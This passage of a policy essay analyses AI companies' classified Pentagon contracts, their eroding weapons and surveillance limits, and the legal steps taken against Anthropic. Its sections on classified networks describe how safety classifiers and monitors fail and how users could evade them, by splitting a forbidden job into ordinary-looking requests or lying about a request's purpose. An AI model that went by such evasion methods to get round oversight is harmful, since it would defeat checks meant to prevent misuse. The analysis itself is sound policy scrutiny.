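It is also unclear what happens if OpenAI's safety stack blocks something lawful. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the stack, but its contract allows the Department to use the models for all lawful purposes. Tillipman thinks the Department would object to such a block, because Hegseth's January memorandum told officials to use models free from constraints on lawful military work. Altman seems to see the problem. He told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".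 If the government accepts the safety stack for that reason, the safeguard depends partly on OpenAI staying ahead of its competitors.

### From the February red line to the July principles

OpenAI's February red line on weapons barred the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems. Its July principles are more permissive. OpenAI now refuses to support systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". People must make informed decisions about the operating conditions, such as the type of target, the area and the length of time, but they do not have to decide on every action. OpenAI gives targeting uses "heightened scrutiny" but does not rule them out.

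Imagine that a commander sends a drone to patrol a small area for two hours and destroy any rocket launcher it finds. An OpenAI model chooses the targets, and nobody approves the individual strikes.

| OpenAI's wording | Would it allow this drone? |
|---|---|
| February red line | No |
| February contract clause | Yes, unless another rule requires human control |
| July principles | Possibly, after closer review |

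OpenAI also says that its contract covers only models in the cloud and that these cannot power fully autonomous weapons. The Decoder noted, however, that a drone could receive targeting decisions from a server.

OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that its principles apply to the company's existing Pentagon work and that the February restrictions are "consistent with" them. This is narrowly true, since a contract can forbid more than a company's general principles do. But the published weapons clause forbids less than the red line. In September an OpenAI spokesman still told Biddle that the signed agreement reflects a ban on using the company's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Either an unpublished term goes further than the published clause, or OpenAI is overstating what it obtained.

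The principles do improve on Anthropic's limit in one way, by requiring human judgment to be "meaningful in practice". OpenAI says it will consider whether reviewers have the time and understanding to challenge the system. An operator who approves a target every 20 seconds would satisfy Anthropic's limit but might fail this test. But OpenAI sets no minimum review time, and to apply the test it would need to know how the military was using the model. In February it said its technical setup would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. In the July document it accepts that its view "may appropriately be limited" in some sensitive settings.

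On surveillance, the principles protect everyone within a government's jurisdiction, including foreign students and visitors whom the contract's reference to US persons may not cover. They apply to the analysis of data as well as its collection, which answers one of Laperruque's questions. But they prohibit only "unauthorized or unconstrained" activity, along with specific abuses such as retaliating against people for exercising their rights. OpenAI could still support the search of two million phones if Pentagon lawyers had authorized it and set some limits.

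OpenAI also tries to protect limits by helping public institutions oversee the government. *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) promised oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for OpenAI products. The company also plans to test tools that would help investigators examine the records behind AI-assisted decisions. These tools could help with the secrecy that weakens legislative oversight, but only where investigators can already get the records. The $5 million is also small compared with a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

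### What Google and xAI accepted

Musk's xAI signed an agreement for classified use of its Grok model before OpenAI signed its own. A defence official confirmed the xAI deal to Axios on 23 February (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard, and Axios reported no exceptions to it.

Google followed in late April with a contract for "any lawful government purpose". The contract is classified, but *The Information* obtained some of its terms. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the two sides agreed that the military should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". It is unclear whether that condition applies only to weapons. If it also applies to surveillance, the Pentagon could conduct domestic mass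 surveillance as long as a human supervised it. The contract also gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions.

Google made a further concession that OpenAI says it refused. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticized his employer for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google said it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

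| Company | Permitted use | Known written limits | Control of safety settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Clauses on surveillance, weapons and high-stakes decisions | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Reported language on surveillance and weapons, with no veto | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
| xAI | All lawful use | None reported | Not public |

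Biddle found that, in the released contract papers, OpenAI's February agreement has a section on "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely, and that the Google and xAI papers have no such section. But the government had not yet released those two companies' agreements for classified networks, which may include a similar section.

A company that accepts lawful use can still turn down individual projects. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build swarms of voice-controlled drones, according to Tom's Hardware. That decision kept Google's engineers off the project, but it does not limit what the military may do with the models Google has since supplied.

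In May a War Department release listed eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Musk's SpaceX, with agreements to put AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Altman had told his staff to expect at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, in effect, "We'll do whatever you want." If OpenAI's software blocks a request, the Pentagon may be able to send it to another company's model.

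## The view that military sales wear limits away

Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to sell to the Pentagon but disagreed about how to protect their limits. Some critics think neither company should have been selling to it at all. Others object less to military work than to its effect on the seller, because they expect a company that starts supplying armed forces to keep finding reasons to relax its limits.

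The prediction that military sales will wear away a company's limits depends on what companies have done. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all loosened their rules between 2024 and 2026. Someone who thinks it is wrong to help an army kill people would object even to a contract whose limits held perfectly, so that objection doesn't depend on this record.

### The case for not selling

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military contracts. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. She began to doubt the company when she learned of Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military. Liguori did not want to help kill people or to build technology that makes it easier to "escalate the brutality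 of war", and no contract term would have met that objection. Her farewell letter also objected to much of DeepMind's work beyond military sales, arguing that racing to deploy general-purpose AI in today's society would do more harm than good.

On 27 April, more than 600 other Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, made a narrower case. They asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work because otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge", according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’*. Google signed its classified contract with the Pentagon the same day, The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reported. In June, a Google director resigned over the company's Pentagon contracts and called resigning "unavoidable", according to Collins's (2026) *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*.

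The employees were right that a supplier cannot guarantee how customers use a product it cannot observe, but the guarantee they asked for is a very high standard. Someone could agree that secrecy rules out a guarantee and still sign the contract, accepting a small risk of misuse in return for better military intelligence.

Some scholars doubt that a company can work for a military without contributing to its weapons. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, called that idea "disingenuous" in The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control. Commenting on the 2025 contract papers that Biddle obtained, Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, said engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Department on AI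 for surveillance, targeting and killing. The papers cover logistics as well as "warfighting".

Suchman's argument is a problem for Anthropic, which refused to let Claude run fully autonomous weapons but allowed it to help plan operations. But taken far enough, the argument would also rule out software that orders food for soldiers. A critic who would allow that software has to draw a line somewhere, as the companies do.

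### What the companies changed

| Company and date | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No using the service to harm people, for example to "develop or use weapons" |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | One general usage policy | Selected government agencies may analyse foreign intelligence, but the bans on weapons and malicious cyber operations remain |
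| Google, February 2025 | No weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Benefits must "substantially outweigh" risks, and work must be consistent with international law and human rights |
| Anthropic, by January 2026 | The June 2024 exceptions | The Pentagon may also conduct offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |

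Google's rule came out of the protest against Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 and dozens resigned the next month, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Google decided not to renew the contract and published its AI principles on 7 June.

Those principles always allowed Google to work with the military. Pichai said the company would continue with noncombat projects such as search and rescue, but he did not explain how anyone would hold it to its word, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. A version of the principles that Google still had online in 2024 stated that the list of forbidden applications "may evolve". DeepMind had a stricter rule. When Google bought the laboratory in 2014, co-founder Demis Hassabis obtained a promise that nobody would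 use its technology for military purposes, according to Perrigo (2025) in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*.

In February 2025 Google removed the list. *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, said AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead its development amid global competition. Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, gave similar reasons in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), saying that many companies and countries now had capable models and that Western democratic values were under threat.

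Hassabis also told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles", arguing that Google had always weighed benefits against harms. The 2018 principles did contain that test, in almost the same words, but applied it to technologies that might cause harm in general. They ruled out weapons and abusive surveillance regardless of the benefits.

Human-rights groups saw Google's decision to drop its pledge as a broken promise. Human Rights Watch (2025) concluded that voluntary guidelines cannot replace law, and Amnesty International urged Google to restore the pledge. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) called the company's new reference to human rights "almost meaningless".

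OpenAI changed its policy on 10 January 2024 without announcing it. It told The Intercept that it wanted a clearer policy based on universal principles that were easy to remember. According to Army Technology, it later added that it was working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the old wording had left doubt about whether it could. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers, thought the new policy put compliance with the law ahead of safety, since developing weapons is often lawful. The new policy still banned developing weapons, but it no longer banned other military uses.

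Anthropic moved in smaller steps. In June 2024 it said it had written exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies. One permitted use it gave as an example was warning of possible military activities early enough for diplomacy to prevent them. The exceptions covered only models at "AI Safety Level 2", a low tier in the company's system for ranking dangerous capabilities.

By October 2025 Anthropic was planning to let agencies conduct cyber operations with a human in the loop, according to Axios' *Anthropic plans national security expansion* (2025). Claude would also make recommendations about foreign intelligence and produce war games and training materials. An unnamed source told Axios that the company had been considering this for months because models across the industry had become more capable and reliable. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California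 found that by January the Pentagon's version of the policy allowed such operations. Anthropic then gave up most of the remaining limits in the talks.

### Money, threats or better models

All of these changes made military sales easier, which fits the view that such sales wear limits away. But a company might also loosen a rule because the world had become more dangerous or its models more reliable.

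Critics most often give a commercial explanation. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that AI companies want Pentagon contracts partly to repay what they borrowed to build data centres. The known contracts are too small for that. If Google's 2025 contract, worth up to $200 million, ran for two years as Anthropic's did, it would bring in at most $100 million a year, about 0.03% of the $350 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in during 2024.

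The prospect of future business is a more likely source of pressure on a company's limits. Valinsky (2026) reports in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* that Congress set aside a large sum in 2025 for the Pentagon to spend on AI and offensive cyber operations, and that technology companies have competed for it. The Decoder (2026) reports in *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* that Anthropic had also invested heavily in national-security work while preparing to go public.

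If money is the cause, companies are likely to loosen limits when a customer asks, whether or not the models or the world have changed. Anthropic's concessions in the talks fit this pattern well, since they came within months of the Department's demand and nothing in the court's account suggests that Claude had become safer for those uses in the meantime.

Hassabis's explanation is that the threats changed, and it has some merit. After Google wrote its pledge, Russia invaded Ukraine, and two weeks before Google withdrew the pledge, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download. But a company responding to new threats should loosen only the rules that stop it from meeting them. Hassabis named cyber defence and protection against biological attacks as the work Google was best suited to do. Google could have written exceptions for both, if its old principles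 forbade them at all. He also told Axios that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, so it is odd that Google deleted its ban on weapons.

OpenAI's explanation has the same weakness. The company said it wanted to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, but one sentence permitting defensive cybersecurity would have been enough. Both companies gave reasons that leave much of what they deleted unexplained, though that doesn't prove they were thinking about sales.

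Anthropic's planned changes of 2025 are the best candidate for the third explanation, improved reliability. A cautious company that trusted its model more, but not completely, might keep a human in the loop for cyber operations. If reliability was the cause, the company should have test results from before the change that cover the uses it went on to allow, and it should tighten its rules when later tests go badly. Axios's source offered only a general statement about the industry. Greater capability alone doesn't justify relaxing the rules, because a more capable model can also do more damage in a cyberattack.

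Anthropic did not strengthen its other protections to make up for the looser policy. Claude Gov's monitor is weaker than the commercial one, so any improvement must have been in the model itself.

Internal records from before each decision would help most in telling the explanations apart, especially if they showed whether sales staff or safety researchers had proposed the change. A company's behavior after losing the customer is also informative, because the company should restore any limits it gave up only to win the contract. Anthropic's public page on exceptions, dated less than two weeks after the company received notice of its designation, keeps the ban on malicious cyber operations. The text is nearly identical to the June 2024 announcement, so Anthropic may have kept its old wording rather than returned to stricter rules.

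Anthropic's page about exceptions also shows how hard it is to follow the company's changes from outside. Anyone could compare Google's principles before and after February 2025, but the Pentagon's looser terms appear in a court ruling and not on Anthropic's page. Anthropic might say that an authorised military operation is not "malicious", but few readers would guess that from the text.

### Can the wearing away stop?

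The two broadest bans on military work were the ones that disappeared, which complicates the case for refusing to sell. OpenAI dropped its prohibition on military use about 18 months before its first large Pentagon contract, and DeepMind's 2014 promise is gone too. Apparently the prospect of sales, or a new view of the world, was enough to start the erosion without years of military sales. A company that refuses all military work still has to make that decision again whenever its leaders, rivals or finances change.

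Companies that do sell argue instead that abstaining leaves the work to less careful suppliers. OpenAI signed within hours of Anthropic's expulsion, and Google and others followed. This would matter little to Liguori, who objects to taking part, and more to someone who judges the choice by its results. But a careful supplier improves the results only if it stays careful, and the critics doubt that it will.

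Alex Turner, the DeepMind scientist who criticised Google's Pentagon contract and then left in June, makes this point from experience in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He describes writing a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms that Google could have offered the Pentagon, and sending it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. They never replied to him, and Google signed a few weeks later. Hassabis had once said he wanted a seat at the table when safety questions came up. Turner asks what that seat has produced, since the final contract contained no binding concession to the employees who had objected.

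Turner can see what Google signed but not what it may have turned down, and he accepts that Hassabis might have prevented something worse. OpenAI's experience also differed, since it won a clause on purchased data after signing. Still, Google's example is hard to reconcile with a belief in influence from within, because its employees had expert advice, a written alternative and the sympathy of the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

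The best evidence that erosion can stop is that Anthropic kept its last two limits in February 2026 despite the government's threats. It had also kept its limits in a smaller dispute in 2025, when law enforcement agencies complained that its usage policy kept them from using Claude for surveillance, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*.

A critic can answer that Anthropic had already given up most of its other limits and may yet give up these. That is possible, but if every refusal counts as a delay, no refusal could be evidence against the theory. A fairer version is that companies give up limits when doing so does little harm to their reputation and keep the few that define them in public. This fits Anthropic's conduct well but Google's less well, since the weapons pledge Google gave up was among the best-known promises any AI company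 had made.

Anthropic's example may also discourage other companies from keeping their limits. The appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A company deciding whether to keep its last limits now knows that the government may blacklist it, not just buy from a competitor.

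## Whether a limit can be enforced inside a classified network

A company that writes limits into a contract still has to find out whether the customer respects them. This is fairly easy with ordinary customers, because their prompts usually travel over the internet to servers the developer can monitor. The Pentagon does its classified work on separate networks. SIPRNet carries classified information and JWICS carries top-secret material, and neither connects to outside networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. To monitor its model there, a developer needs software inside the network, staff with security clearances to read the results, and the government's permission for both.

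### What Anthropic and OpenAI can see and stop

Anthropic's control over Claude Gov ended once it supplied the model to the Department or a main contractor, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in August. Even the usage policy reached the Department indirectly, through the Department's platform partners, which had agreed to it.

In its February account, OpenAI describes a very different arrangement, in which it keeps the model in the cloud and runs a set of safeguards around it, including classifiers. A classifier is a program, usually much smaller than the main model, that reads prompts or answers and sorts them, for example into harmless and suspicious. OpenAI says it can update these classifiers and that its own security-cleared staff are "in the loop".

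| Question | Anthropic (Claude Gov) | OpenAI (February agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company read prompts? | No | Not stated |
| Does a monitor check prompts? | Yes, it gives them risk scores | Yes, through classifiers |
| Can the company see the monitor's results? | No | Implied, since OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines |
| Can the monitor block a request? | No | Implied, but not stated |
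| Can the company change the system while the military is using it? | No, it can only supply a new model | Yes, it can update the classifiers |
| Can the company shut the system down? | No | Not stated, though it could end the contract after a breach |
| Main evidence | An executive's sworn statement, which the government did not rebut | The company's public account |

Nearly everything in the OpenAI column is based only on the company's own statements. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language in March, OpenAI's spokesperson sent links to Altman's earlier statements. The released contract papers do confirm one claim, about staff. Biddle reported that an amendment dated 27 February lets OpenAI place engineers with military units, including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. The amendment says these engineers will help government employees set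 up and use the system. They might notice a forbidden use while doing that, but looking for one isn't part of the job it describes. The section on oversight may cover this, but the government blacked it out.

The Anthropic column is better supported. It comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, and government lawyers relied on his description of how the Pentagon tests models. But Anthropic had a motive to understate its control, because the Pentagon was accusing it of being a potential saboteur. In April the D.C. Circuit asked whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The company replied that it had no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

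The most convincing evidence is that the government stopped trying to prove that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, though it had every reason to do so. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second sworn declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model.

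In an earlier account from March, *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described Anthropic as having more control. He cited public and private sources for the claim that Claude Gov's classifiers could refuse requests outright and that Anthropic engineers could monitor queries. Ramasamy's sworn statement deserves more weight. Still, Judge Lin wrote only that Anthropic lacked "direct visibility", so engineers working alongside military users may have seen some of those users' activity.

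OpenAI had the opposite motive from Anthropic's, since it gained from describing strong controls to critics who thought it had given too much away. It also said that other companies had relied mainly on usage policies in national-security work, which was roughly true of Anthropic. But Altman told staff in early March that OpenAI would work out technical protections with the Department step by step, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. Neither side appears to have published the result.

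If OpenAI has described its controls accurately, it has more power over a working military system than Anthropic ever had. That is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's stated fear that Anthropic would interfere during an operation. Either the Pentagon trusts OpenAI much more, or OpenAI's controls are weaker in practice than it described in its announcement.

Even less is public about the other suppliers. Google reportedly adjusts its safety settings when the government asks, and xAI has not disclosed what it can see. In July, two months after the Department announced agreements with eight companies, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that it had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

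### The work of reading the alerts

Suppose OpenAI's classifiers work as described. Someone still has to decide what to do when they flag a request, and forbidden requests are probably rare. The following figures are invented to show the scale of the job:

| Item | Assumption or result |
|---|---|
| Requests per day | 1,000,000 |
| Requests that cross a red line | 100 |
| Forbidden requests the classifier catches | 95 |
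| Ordinary requests it flags by mistake (0.5%) | About 5,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | Fewer than 1 in 50 |
| Time to review every alert at 3 minutes each | About 255 hours a day |

The reviewing would take 32 people with security clearances, each working eight hours a day. OpenAI could avoid most of that labour by letting the software block every flagged request, but this would also block about 5,000 legitimate requests a day. Michael's complaint about models that fail troops in combat would apply to many of those blocked requests. A company could instead use a less sensitive classifier, which would miss more of the forbidden uses.

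A classifier may also lack the context to identify a forbidden request. A request to list everyone who visited an address looks much the same whether the address is in Tehran or Toledo, Ohio, unless the classifier has information about where the data came from. An analyst could also split a forbidden job into dozens of requests that each look ordinary. A reviewer who saw the whole sequence and knew the mission might recognize the job, but the military would have to share that information with a supplier.

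### Whether staying in the cloud rules out autonomous weapons

OpenAI says its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons under the contract because such weapons would require "edge deployment", which means running the model on the weapon or another device in the field. OpenAI does not explain why they would, but it is probably because a weapon working alone can't depend on a distant server, since an enemy may jam the connection or the answer may arrive too late.

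This is right for some weapons. A drone in the last seconds of an attack may not have time to send images to a data centre and wait for a large model to reply. But a drone with a working connection could still receive its targets from a server.

The model could also finish its work before the drone takes off. For example, it could go through a night of surveillance footage and produce a list of coordinates by morning, and simpler software on the drone could then find and hit them. Biddle cites an August *New York Times* report on fully autonomous drones that run machine-learning software on Nvidia chips, so the technology needed on the drone already exists. AI can have a large effect on who gets attacked even when it isn't on or near a weapon. Military leaders have credited Project Maven, which analyses drone and satellite footage, with greatly reducing the time needed to identify and strike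 targets, according to the Brennan Center.

| Job for the model | Does cloud-only deployment prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Guide a drone while an enemy jams its connection | Yes |
| Send targets to a drone with a working connection | No |
| Choose targets hours before an attack | No |

The last two jobs amount to fully autonomous warfare if attacks happen without a person deciding on each one. The server's location doesn't show whether a person does, so OpenAI's argument rules out only one way of building an autonomous weapon. OpenAI has to rely on its contract and monitoring to address the others.

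Keeping the model in the cloud also avoids putting copies on thousands of devices and gives OpenAI a place to run its classifiers. But cloud hosting does not automatically let the developer see how the model is used. Outside cloud companies helped test Claude Gov, which suggests that it ran at least partly on their systems, yet Anthropic could not read the prompts.

### Refusals trained into the model

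A trained refusal is part of the model, so it still works on a network with no connection to the developer. But a user may get around it by lying about what the request is for.

The Department can test a model for unwanted refusals before relying on it. According to the District Court, testers give each new version of Claude prompts that imitate real work and compare its behavior with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not supervise this testing and only responds to feedback. Testers will miss some rare refusals but should find most refusals that would affect everyday work.

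Anthropic's two disputed limits were only written terms. The D.C. Circuit still upheld the company's supply chain risk designation, partly because Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory push updates to it, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A supplier can therefore face suspicion for training limits into its model, although limits of this kind are the most likely to work on an isolated network.

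### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon has tried to influence trained refusals directly by asking OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates." The request became public through a freedom-of-information lawsuit that The Intercept brought with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, from the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

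OpenAI and the Pentagon say the clause comes from a draft that OpenAI rejected. The Intercept had reasons to think otherwise. Its request covered only final, signed documents, and none of the papers it received was labeled a draft. The clause appears in an update numbered P00003, and a separate document signed by both sides on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to an update with that number.

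The government's lawyer said this was the signed version but retracted the statement hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide in Michael's office, then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the real contract.

The complete text of the signed update would settle the matter, but neither side appears to have released it. The signed document does not settle it, because a draft and a final version could have the same number. The confusion is still worrying because the government's own lawyer could not reliably identify the contract in force, and officials would need to know which text applied if a dispute arose over a refused request.

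The Department may have wanted only to reduce mistaken refusals. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 10,000 military requests, 50 of them by mistake and 10 for good reason. Fixing the 50 mistakes would help the military without weakening any safeguard. But a developer that promises "minimal" refusals has a reason to remove the other 10 too. The Department could instead have asked for a low refusal rate on an agreed list of legitimate tasks, which testers could measure.

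### How suppliers found out about disputed uses

The US military used Claude in the January raid that captured Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera report cited in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Anthropic apparently could not tell from its own systems how the military had used Claude, since one of its executives reportedly had to ask Palantir.

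According to Biddle, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". The reported use took place during the six-month phase-out. Fox News reported that the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said humans made the final decisions. If humans did make those decisions, the use did not break Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons, but Anthropic had no independent way to check. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, and he said he did not know.

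This also weakens Anthropic's statement in February that, to the best of its knowledge, its two limits had not affected a single mission. A company that cannot read prompts would learn that a mission had been blocked, or had ignored the limits, only if someone told it. It also cannot easily confirm that the military has stopped using Claude for war. When CNBC asked in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael answered, "Not for sort of war activities," according to Freedom Bunker.

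A limit can also fail when the customer buys through another company. TechRadar, citing OpenAI employees, reported that in 2023, while OpenAI still banned military use, the Pentagon had access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which did not apply the same policies.

Microsoft is the clearest case of a supplier finding and stopping a forbidden military use. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, with *+972* and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. In May the company had said that a review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

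After the August report, Microsoft started a new review with an outside law firm. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, without reading the customer's files, and found support for parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry.

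Microsoft could cut off these services because it ran the cloud. OpenAI might be able to do the same if its controls work as it says. But Microsoft could not tell from running the cloud what customers were doing with it, partly because it had promised not to look at their content. OpenAI's classifiers and cleared staff are supposed to give OpenAI that information, but nobody outside the company and the government can yet check whether they do.

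The reporters who exposed Unit 8200 relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources at the company and in Israeli intelligence. An American who leaked similar details about a classified program could go to prison, so a Pentagon supplier is less likely to learn about a forbidden use of its product from a newspaper.

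## How far a government may punish a supplier that refuses

A government that can't get the terms it wants from a supplier can buy from someone else, end existing contracts, keep the supplier out of other companies' government work, or order the supplier to deliver anyway. In February and March 2026, the Trump administration took or threatened each of these steps against Anthropic.

| Step | Usual legal basis | What happened to Anthropic |
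|---|---|---|
| Declining to buy | Agencies choose their own suppliers | Hegseth told the company he had many other vendors |
| Ending a contract | Most federal contracts let the government cancel for its own convenience | The Department cancelled its contracts |
| Excluding the supplier from other companies' government work | Debarment, or the statutes on supply chain risk | Hegseth designated the company under Sections 3252 and 4713 |
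| Compelling supply | The Defense Production Act | Hegseth threatened to use the Act |

The Supreme Court held in 1940 that the government may decide, much as a private business does, whom it deals with and on what terms. Anthropic hasn't disputed this. But even declining to buy can be illegal if officials do it for the wrong reason. In 1996 the Court heard the case of a Kansas trash hauler who said he had lost his county contract because he criticized the county commissioners. It ruled that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers government contractors, although judges must weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer. Much of the litigation over Anthropic is likewise about whether the government punished the company for what it refused to sign or for what it said.

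Exclusion is harsher because it disrupts the supplier's deals with other companies. Agencies normally exclude a company through debarment, a penalty for conduct such as fraud or very poor work. The company gets notice and a chance to reply, and the penalty usually lasts no more than three years. Hegseth instead used two statutes that Congress wrote to protect the supply chain, and he set no end date.

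### Whether the government could compel supply

A supplier that deliberately refuses a priority order under the Defense Production Act commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Such an order is simple enough for a factory that already makes the product the government wants. Hegseth, however, wanted Claude without Anthropic's restrictions, which might have meant several different things:

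| Possible order | Would the Act allow it? |
|---|---|
| Supply the existing Claude Gov ahead of other customers' orders | Probably |
| Supply it without the two contractual limits | Unclear |
| Train a new version that refuses less | Doubtful |

The doubts come from the Commerce Department's rules for these orders. Unless Commerce directs otherwise, a supplier may reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for an item the supplier doesn't supply. Anthropic could argue that its two limits were established terms, since they had always been in its policy for the Pentagon. The government could reply that the phrase refers to things like price and delivery, or Commerce could override the exception. Anthropic could more easily argue that a retrained model is a product it doesn't supply. No court appears to have decided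 how these rules apply to an AI model.

Compulsion might also violate the First Amendment. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because this would force her to express a message she disagreed with. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, argues that the same principle probably protects Anthropic from having to meet the Pentagon's demands. This argument seems strongest against an order to retrain Claude, since Anthropic would have to teach the model values the company rejects. It is weaker against an order to delete a contract clause, which changes what the customer may do but not what Anthropic expresses.

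Amodei had said that the threat of compulsion contradicted the risk label, and Judge Lin agreed. A defender of Hegseth could answer that a model can be both indispensable and risky, and that the problem is relying heavily on a supplier you distrust. That worry is reasonable, but compelling supply would have made the problem worse, because the Pentagon would have been putting more of Claude into military systems while giving a company it considered hostile a new grievance.

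The phase-out had a milder version of this problem. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the Department was banning contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

Lawfare reported that by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act in favour of the designation and the government-wide ban. Trump still threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to compel cooperation during the phase-out, with "major civil and criminal consequences", but did not say which law he would rely on. The government never used the Act against Anthropic, so neither court decided what the Act could have required.

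### Sections 3252 and 4713

In 2010 Congress passed the law that became Section 3252, because it feared that the military was open to attack through the products it bought from a global technology industry. A Senate report mentioned counterfeit and malicious code. In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 4713 followed in 2018, the year after the government told civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company.

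| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The secretary of war | The head of an agency |
| What it protects | National-security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
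| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, with a chance to respond, unless the need is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

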